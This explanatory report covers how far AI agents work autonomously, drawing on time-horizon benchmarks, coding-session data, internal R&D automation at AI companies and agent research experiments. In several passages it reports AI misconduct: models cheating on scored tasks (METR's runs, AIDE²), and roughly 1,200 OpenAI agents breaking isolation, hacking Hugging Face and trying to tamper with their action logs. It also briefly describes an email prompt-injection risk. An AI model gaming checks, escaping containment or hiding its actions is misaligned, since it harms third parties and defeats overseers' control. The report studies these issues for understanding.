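Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures that were in the data file behind METR's page in October 2026. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
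| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

These models are all several generations behind the current leaders, which presumably do better. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). It adds tasks that take people much longer and some that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

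Even the older figures support the view that unreliability is temporary. The 50% horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023, and METR finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. In early 2026, some readers of an online post called *METR Time Horizons* suspected that the 80% horizon was falling behind the 50% horizon. Mythos suggests otherwise, since its 80% horizon is almost four times that of Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. But the confidence intervals are too wide for one model to settle the question.

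AI time horizons can double steadily even if some doublings are much easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The early growth from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

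### Why the gap matters to a deployer

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, so a company that gives it jobs of that length can expect half of them to fail. For four out of five to succeed, the jobs have to be about a tenth as long. Even then, a failure rate of one in five would be far too high for an agent that pays insurance claims.

Extending the fitted curve for the Mythos preview to a 99% success rate gives a rough horizon of only three or four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the rough estimate shows how much a horizon can shrink when a deployer needs an agent to be right nearly every time.

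The success rate a deployer needs depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can spot it, as a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out. If a software team has good tests, an agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful, because the team can throw away the failures and run it again. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one without redoing the work, the same agent saves no time. The 50% horizon is a reasonable guide for a team with reliable tests that are easy to run. The 80% horizon suits most other deployers better, and many would want something stricter.

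The size of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is also evidence against independent errors. If errors occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (log 0.8 divided by log 0.5 is 0.32). In METR's data it is between about a tenth and a quarter. Agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than independent errors would predict from the 50% horizon. Clustering would produce this pattern, since a model fails some short tasks every time and never fails some long ones.

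METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and usually don't involve dealing with other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on such tasks with data from inside two AI companies, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Yet OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The gap in length between tasks agents complete about half the time and tasks they complete reliably seems to be at least as wide in real work as in METR's tests.

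Naam's ratios probably overstate the problem. The 26.7 hours is a projection from a general index of AI capability, not something METR measured. Real workloads also include jobs that nobody could complete as described, whereas METR tries to weed out such tasks. But the direction is believable, because METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their scores drop substantially when the scoring is holistic rather than automatic. Epoch AI had a similar experience when it tried six recent models on its own staff's work: none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

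### What better models may not fix

Slow feedback, like that faced by the insurance agent's team, is the strongest reason to expect some limits to last. If a new model makes half as many errors, the team will need months of cases to find out, and by then there will be another new model. Until the team knows, it has good reason to keep its experts checking the agent's work.

Slow feedback also slows improvement in the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress has recently sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. In fields without quick checks, models may therefore improve more slowly, and deployers may struggle to tell when they have improved.

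Automatic checks can also fail when an agent learns to satisfy the check without doing the job. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours that its software had scored as successes, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not give it a reliable time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. A business with weaker tests than METR's might not notice the cheating. In this respect, a more capable model could need closer supervision, at least until developers can stop it from cheating.

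Legal responsibility is harder to assess. The company that deploys an agent is usually responsible for its harmful decisions, so it may want a named employee to approve certain decisions however good the agent is. Some rules also require limits directly. For instance, the safety-regulated firm that could not use its agents routinely had to document the bounds of any tool's behaviour. A more consistent agent might satisfy that rule, but the firm would first have to set those bounds, so the agent would still be limited to specific tasks.

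Few engineers regard such rules as their main problem, however. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 17% ranked compliance as their top challenge and 3% ranked governance first, while far more chose reliability and other core technical performance. That counts against the idea that law is the main reason agents are narrow today. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if agents became reliable, because a team building a tightly restricted agent has already avoided many of the legal questions. The survey also would not include projects that lawyers had stopped.

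Security is a firmer reason for the limits to last. An agent that reads incoming email may receive a message from an attacker telling it to forward confidential files. A better model would fall for this less often, but an agent without permission to send files can't forward them at all. Pan and colleagues found that teams currently put quality and correctness ahead of security, and rely on restrictions such as read-only access to provide security as a side effect. A team that lifted those restrictions because its agent had become reliable would lose that protection.

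The remaining reason is that many buyers want a specified result. A retailer that buys an agent to handle refunds wants it to follow the store's policy, and has little use for one that rewrites the policy, even if the new version is better. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed builds voice agents with separate tools and local dialogue for each client, which suggests that clients have specific demands. But the researchers interviewed people who build agents, not those who buy them. Buyers' wishes may also change as they see what agents can do, and many companies already pay consultants to advise them on what their goals should be.

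### Who decides what in coding sessions

Pan and colleagues suggest that human review has "a potential to endure as a deliberate design principle", but their interviews can't show that teams would still choose it if models were much better than those of 2025.

Limits on deployed agents appear to have loosened fastest where their work is easy to check, above all in coding. The evidence is indirect but fairly persuasive. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Either job would take a person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect, but better than expected from their measured time horizons. Both jobs have very precise specifications, and an agent can test its work thousands of times without asking anyone.

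Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

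Claude took about ten actions per user instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. These figures are not directly comparable with the ten-step limit in the earlier survey, since a Claude Code user may return after ten actions simply because the job is done. Anthropic also left out sessions that run without a user, which are a substantial share of use and probably include many of the longest runs.

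Users whom Claude rated as experts in a task handed over more of it at a time, setting off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with five for novices. This suggests that limits on agents don't come only from distrust of the model, since experts can see more of its mistakes. Experts can also say more exactly what they want and recognise faster whether they have got it. Some of the difference arises because experts bring different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and several other factors, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions.

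Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. By Anthropic's strictest measure, which requires evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above succeeded in 28% to 33%. Anthropic does not know what happened to the code afterwards, and a model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts. If it rated some users as more expert partly because their sessions went smoothly, the figures would exaggerate the effect of expertise.

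These figures fit a mixed answer better than either of the opening views. In coding, people already let Claude make most of the decisions about how to do the work, while they make most of the decisions about what to do. They may keep choosing the goals even if Claude could choose well, because the software belongs to them or their employer and they usually arrive with something they want the software to do. A better model could take over more of the remaining execution while people still made most of the planning decisions.

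### A long run with a fixed goal

A recent mathematics project shows how far agents can go on these terms. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of mathematical symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

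The staff chose the theorem and gave the agents an initial blueprint based on the published proof, but the route could still change. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project found a problem in a published argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and that the finished proof works around it.

This project could tolerate mistakes by its agents because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. An agent that makes a mistake can try again, and its failed attempts never enter the proof. Without this check, even a tiny error rate would probably have left a mistake somewhere. The proof contains 2.05 million declarations (individual definitions, lemmas and the like), and if each one had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the whole proof would be flawless only about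 13% of the time.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups must define families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, but it is tiny compared with 43 million lines of Lean, so human review did not have to grow with the length of the run.

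Few businesses have a checker like Lean. A bank can't run a program that confirms a loan was wise, and an agent that worked on loans for 24 days would leave its supervisors with 24 days of decisions to examine. Where a good checker exists, deployers could plausibly let agents run for weeks without review and still keep the goal as fixed as a refund agent's. Axiom's agents, for example, never had to decide which theorem was worth proving.

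## How AI companies use agents to build their own models

AI companies give their own agents far more work than most customers do. Much of this work can be checked automatically, as Axiom's proof was, for example by running tests on code or detecting whether a training job has crashed. Agents now write most of the code at some of these companies and help keep training runs going, while people decide what to build and which results to believe.

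Outsiders know how AI companies use agents to build their own models mainly through what the companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary" releases. Outside checks have limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

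### Who writes the code at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detail. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's main codebase. By May 2026, Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 80%. In a securities filing that October, the company reported more than 90% for September.

The 80% figure is probably an underestimate. Anthropic's system for tracing who wrote each line has gaps, and the lines it does not credit to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more, but they also counted scripts and experimental code. The September figure may therefore reflect a broader definition as well as real growth since May.

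Output per engineer has risen too. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, as models worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the October filing, the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times.

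Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The problem is clearer in the later figure. If both figures use the same measure, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, whereas METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, according to a summary by Globaia. Code output is also growing outside the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, an annual rate of roughly 14 billion, though few people would claim that programmers have become 14 times as productive.

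Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so the fixes were useful but didn't save it four years of labour.

The quality of AI-written code is harder to judge. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, argues that it is generally sloppier and less reliable than code written by engineers, and that often nobody, including the AI, understands how a piece of it fits into the larger system. Many of Anthropic's staff, however, think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. The essay also points out that sloppy code does limited harm in much of AI research, because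 experiments tend to be small and self-contained. The harm could be greater in the software that controls a large training run, where a subtle bug could waste weeks of computing time.

How often an agent finishes the job is more informative than how much it writes. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions by difficulty, and the hardest are open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of these, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic considers it two to three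 days of work.

Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, counting those where the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. A bug that surfaced a week later would not change that judgment. The mix of problems also changes as engineers learn what to hand over, and Anthropic cautions that this can move the success rate in the short term. Still, 50 points is a large rise, and staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less often over the past year. Both trends concern problems that an engineer had already decided were worth solving.

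### When people can't review the code fast enough

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. If engineers merge eight times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic connects the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a code change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an agent writes it ten times faster, the total falls from ten hours to 2.8, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agent wrote it instantly, the two hours of review would limit the speedup to a factor of five.

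The obvious remedy is to automate the review as well. Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that using this tool on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is valuable because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the rest would still have reached users.

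Claude may also be worse at catching mistakes in its own work than in people's work. The insurance agent's team faced a similar risk when it used one model to score another's answers. At Anthropic, versions of one model family write the code, review it and judge whether the session went well. Human review is the main protection against errors they all share, but people are running short of time to do it.

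*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's own study of its workforce, describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents can produce. The shortage of attention extends beyond programmers, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. They have turned to monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing, which the study calls "meta-work".

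Junior technical positions now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and its managers emphasise autonomy and judgement more than technical expertise. This could cause problems later, because engineers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing it for years.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Writing code is only part of making a model. To cover the rest, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September 2026, alongside measurements of how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. For the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 kinds of work. Claude then researched each kind and rated it on the scale from AL0 to AL5.

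For August 2026, the index put 26% of the work at AL4, where AI leads and people supervise. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AL4 share was 1% in March. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

The "more than 90%" is less dramatic than it sounds, because about two thirds of the work is at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely and make the decisions. The 26% depends on where Claude drew the subjective line between AL3 and AL4. If Claude had rated a tenth of the AL3 work one level higher, the figure would have been about 32%.

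An obvious weakness is that Claude rates work it helped to do. It might overrate its own contribution or miss human contributions that left no trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers worked out what to ask for. Some evidence suggests that Claude can judge its own work fairly. In a separate test, Anthropic had a copy of Claude compare the next steps that models proposed in research sessions with the steps the researchers had taken. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. But it could see how each session turned out, while a rater deciding between AL3 and AL4 has no outcome to check its answer against.

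If Claude was equally generous in rating March and August, both percentages would be too high, but the rise from 1% to 26% would still reflect a real change. The absence of AL5 ratings is also believable, because a rater biased in favor of AI would have been more likely to give some. The ratings cover whole kinds of work, though, so agents may still do some individual tasks entirely alone.

Any such percentage also depends on how much weight each task gets. The table below shows an invented team whose 100 tasks have roughly the same spread of levels as the index.

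| Level | Number of tasks | Hours each would take a person | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL4 | 26 | 2 | 26% | 11% |
| AL3 | 66 | 4 | 66% | 55% |
| AL2 or below | 8 | 20 | 8% | 34% |

AI leads 26% of this team's tasks, but those tasks account for only 11% of the hours a person would need to do all the work. The share is lower by hours because the AL4 tasks are shorter on average. Neither figure measures importance. For example, a decision to abandon a line of research might take an hour and determine what everyone does for the next six months.

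The AL4 share also depends on which tasks are counted. A sample from internal records can only include work that leaves records, so it would capture much of what agents do but miss the thinking a researcher does on the way home. The pool of tasks also grows as agents make small jobs easier. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its staff, 27% of the work done with Claude's help would not have happened otherwise, according to the summary *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. If agents lead most of these extra jobs, the AL4 share rises even though people have handed over none of their old work. A fixed list of tasks would avoid this but would miss new kinds of work.

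Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could rate a sample of the tasks themselves, which would show how far Claude's ratings can be trusted. They would still have to decide what to count and how to weight it.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI relies more on records of what its researchers do. In September 2026, it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because OpenAI both set the goal and judged that it had met it, the usage data behind the announcement are more informative than the "research intern" label.

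At the start of 2026, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, that had risen to more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Until June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

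Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. This ratio isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which covers its research organisation rather than employees in general. Both ratios also measure running time, so an agent that spends the night repeating a failed approach adds as many hours as one that spends it solving the problem.

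OpenAI also classified the text its agents produced, using Epoch AI's list of tasks, which groups the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text.

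The amount of text is a poor guide to influence, because a decision may take one sentence while a program takes thousands of lines. But the small share of planning fits OpenAI's own description, in which people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

The most convincing evidence in OpenAI's account is a drop in requests for human technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also declined in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's ratings of the agents. Researchers with broken experiments evidently found the agents good enough to stop asking people.

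Longer jobs still need supervision. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include much of the more exploratory research. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it may take them hours or days.

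The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI has also risen, reaching a record in August 2026. The company notes that its supply of computing power has grown considerably since 2025, so agents can't account for all of the increase. Google has released less information about how its staff use AI day to day. Chan and colleagues cite the company as saying that staff use AI, to varying degrees, for nearly all coding, technical design and brainstorming of research ideas.

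### Where people still lead: the ZGCM-1 ratings

A much smaller project shows more clearly which parts of model development agents can take on. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a language model with about seven billion parameters that a team at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence trained from scratch and released openly. Each researcher directed groups of agents throughout the project. The agents carried out tasks, inspected the results and tried again, using a shared collection of tested scripts, workflows and lessons from past debugging.

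Nine core contributors then rated how autonomous the agents had been at each stage on a five-level scale. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4, while model architecture and learning algorithms were at level 2. Anthropic uses a different scale, so a 4 here does not mean AL4, and the order of the stages is more useful than the numbers.

One of the team's design decisions suggests why the ratings differ so much. A language model uses attention to relate each word to the words before it, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. The team compared six versions of attention, training each on the same amount of text with the same eight chips. It chose one that uses local attention, which looks only at nearby text, in most layers, because this ran fastest and matched the accuracy of full attention. An agent can run such a comparison and pick the best version. Choosing which versions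 to test takes more knowledge of what might work, though even for this the team had a precedent, since Google's Gemma 3 already used the same ratio of local-attention to full-attention layers.

The ZGCM-1 ratings are weak evidence because they come from nine people judging their own project, and a model of this size is far simpler to train than a frontier model. Still, the ratings agree with the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though the methods were very different. OpenAI classified text, and Anthropic asked Claude to judge. In all three accounts, agents do more of the building and running than of deciding what to build.

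### How internal agents differ from deployed ones

Internal agents run longer between human instructions than other deployed agents. Most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025 stopped for input within ten steps. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a staff study from the same year, reports that the average number of consecutive actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Neither figure reflects current practice at the AI companies. Anthropic says agents can now delegate hours of work to other agents.

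AI companies also use far more agents than businesses such as insurers do. An insurer typically builds one agent for one procedure and runs it case by case. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, and some of those agents start other agents.

People still choose the goals in both settings, just as Claude Code's users made about 70% of the planning decisions by Anthropic's count. But the goals differ in how much they leave open. The insurance agent's team specified three questions to answer in a set order, while the engineer with the crashing training jobs specified only that they should stop crashing. An engineer who delegates this way makes fewer of the small decisions that used to come up during the work, and has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

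The AI companies can do this partly because their staff know the models well and can often check the result quickly. If a fix doesn't stop the crashes, they find out within hours. The companies also have more to gain, since every week they save on research may bring forward their next product.

The riskiest difference is how much access the agents have. Six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access, whereas agents at AI companies write to the main codebase and work on live training clusters. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to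 tamper with the records of their actions.

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. In August it imposed further limits on its Astra model, which showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, and the increase in computing power for those models offset about 85% of the drop.

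## Experiments in which agents carry out AI research

Inside AI companies, people can step in whenever an agent gets stuck, so it is hard to tell how much research the agent could have done alone. In an experiment, researchers decide what to give the agent, leave it to work and measure what it produces. The results depend heavily on how much of the thinking people have done beforehand. Agents can now beat skilled people at raising a score that someone else has chosen, but in mid-2026 they failed badly when they had to work out for themselves what would count as a good answer.

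### Making a fixed program better

The most restricted experiment is a speed test that Anthropic runs each time it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

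Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it does not measure a real-world training speedup. Engineers have presumably already tuned the code for frontier models, so an agent would speed it up much less. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all do the same task. The comparison with people is less complete because it gives the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup, not the best a person could do. An expert with a month might get much further.

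Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, built a similar loop called autoresearch. As VentureBeat describes it, the agent gets a script that trains a small language model and a fixed amount of computing for each run, typically five minutes on one chip. It picks a possible improvement, such as a different number of layers, edits the script and trains the model. It keeps the change if this lowers the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on, and otherwise undoes it. In one overnight run, the agent ran 126 experiments and cut the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or about 3%.

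In a longer run of two days, the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). About 97% of its ideas failed, but each took only a few minutes to test. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster. This second test is important because an agent that makes 700 attempts to improve the same score will probably keep some changes that were just lucky. The changes might still be useless for a frontier model. Five-minute runs favour ideas that help early in training, and the agent would discard an idea that helped only after weeks of training.

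### Training a model from a raw base

Post-training gives an agent many more choices, because it has to find data, pick training methods and decide what order to use them in. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw four-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, and each had eight chips. The researchers gave them a one-sentence goal, to raise the model's score on six tests as high as possible, and no advice on how to do the research. The agents could use public data and the output of models they had trained themselves, but could not call on any other model. The researchers also held back a second set of six tests, which covered the same skills with different questions, and the agents never knew it existed.

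After 104 hours, the agents had raised the model's score from 15.9 to 67.3. Alibaba's own post-trained version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 66.5. On the hidden tests, the agents' model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's 47.9. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so the agents' model matched Alibaba's on average but did not clearly beat it.

| Hidden test | Raw model | Agents' model | Alibaba's instruct model | Alibaba's reasoning model |
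|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 33.3 | 42.5 | 60.5 |
| Logic | 10.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 92.0 |
| Code | 14.7 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 55.1 |
| Knowledge | 12.7 | 43.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 13.0 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 46.5 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 74.1 |
| Average | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 63.0 |

The agents' model is clearly worse than Alibaba's instruct model at mathematics and logic, but its higher scores in other areas offset this. If multi-step action were excluded, it would average 42.9 on the hidden tests, compared with 44.1 for the instruct model. Alibaba's separate reasoning model scores well above both.

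The agents mostly combined well-known methods. They trained the model on public examples of step-by-step reasoning, used reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of several versions, and then trained the result on the best of its own answers. The most inventive step came from one agent that noticed its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as five of the six tests required. Reinforcement learning wasn't fixing this, because during training the model picked its words with some randomness and so rarely got stuck. The agent changed the training so that in a quarter of its practice answers the model always chose the most likely word. With this change and a new set of practice problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3, and within hours the other three agents had copied the idea.

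The agents were weaker at questioning their early choices. Within the first hour, all four picked the same public collection as their main source of training examples, and none ran a controlled comparison with another source. They caught many problems with the format and length of their data but rarely checked whether the answers in it were correct. One agent noted that some answers looked "like noise" and planned a filter, but never ran it. Progress also slowed sharply. The score passed 60 within a day, at a cost of about $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more.

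Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign, with one small model, so a repeat might go differently. Other developers had used stronger models to write much of the public data, so the agents' model learned indirectly from those models. The result is still impressive for about $11,800, of which the agents' inference cost only $1,074. But people had done the pretraining, and the finished model is far weaker than the agents that trained it, so the agents did not build their own successor.

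Agents can also decide how to spend a training budget. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine learning tasks in which an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 per task for computing and data. Stronger agents reliably got better results with more money. The agents built separate models for the tasks and did not change their own weights, though Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presents this as AI spending money to improve itself.

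None of these projects required a new training technique. When Owen and Bye asked agents to devise one, the agents achieved at most 15% of the gains of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-devised method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing in the attempt. The test used only one technique for comparison, but its result is consistent with Athanor, where agents did well by recombining published work.

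### Rewriting the research agent

An agent can try to improve the software that does the research instead of training a model. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes AIDE², a system from their company, Weco AI, that consists of one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and a score to raise. It edits the code, runs it and checks the score, repeating this until it has used up a fixed budget, then hands in one solution. The outer loop does the same thing to the research agent's own code. A second agent proposes a rewrite, and the system tests the rewritten research agent on a range of tasks, grading its solutions on data it hasn't seen. If the average grade beats the best so far, the new version replaces the old one. Every version has the same budget, so none can win just by using more. The language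 models behind both agents never change, so only the scaffold improves.

Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which its staff had developed over two years, got 0.749. The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four outside benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks.

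The rewrites dealt with practical problems. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so it could use its whole budget refining one mediocre idea. The final version switches between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and leaves more of the budget for experiments. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of cases in which the agent cheated, by raising its score without a matching real improvement, fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's agent.

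These gains accumulated because each accepted rewrite built on the one before. However, Weco's human-built agent proposed all 99 rewrites and stayed the same throughout. The research agent got better at research, but the run did not show that it got better at improving research agents, which recursive self-improvement requires.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this in an "ignition test". They put the best version from the first 50 rounds in charge of the outer loop for three new runs, and compared these with three runs led by Weco's agent. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, while Weco's took about 40, so it may be faster at making improvements. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent led only three runs, and more runs would have been prohibitively expensive.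 Two other full runs of the original experiment accepted only two and four rewrites, so the run with seven was the best of three.

### An open problem with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave agents the unsolved problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The study used two small public models, one about eight times the size of the other. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

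The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and S is its accuracy after training with only the weak model's help. If W were 60% and C were 80%, a method that got the strong model to 65% would recover a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents shared their findings through a forum.

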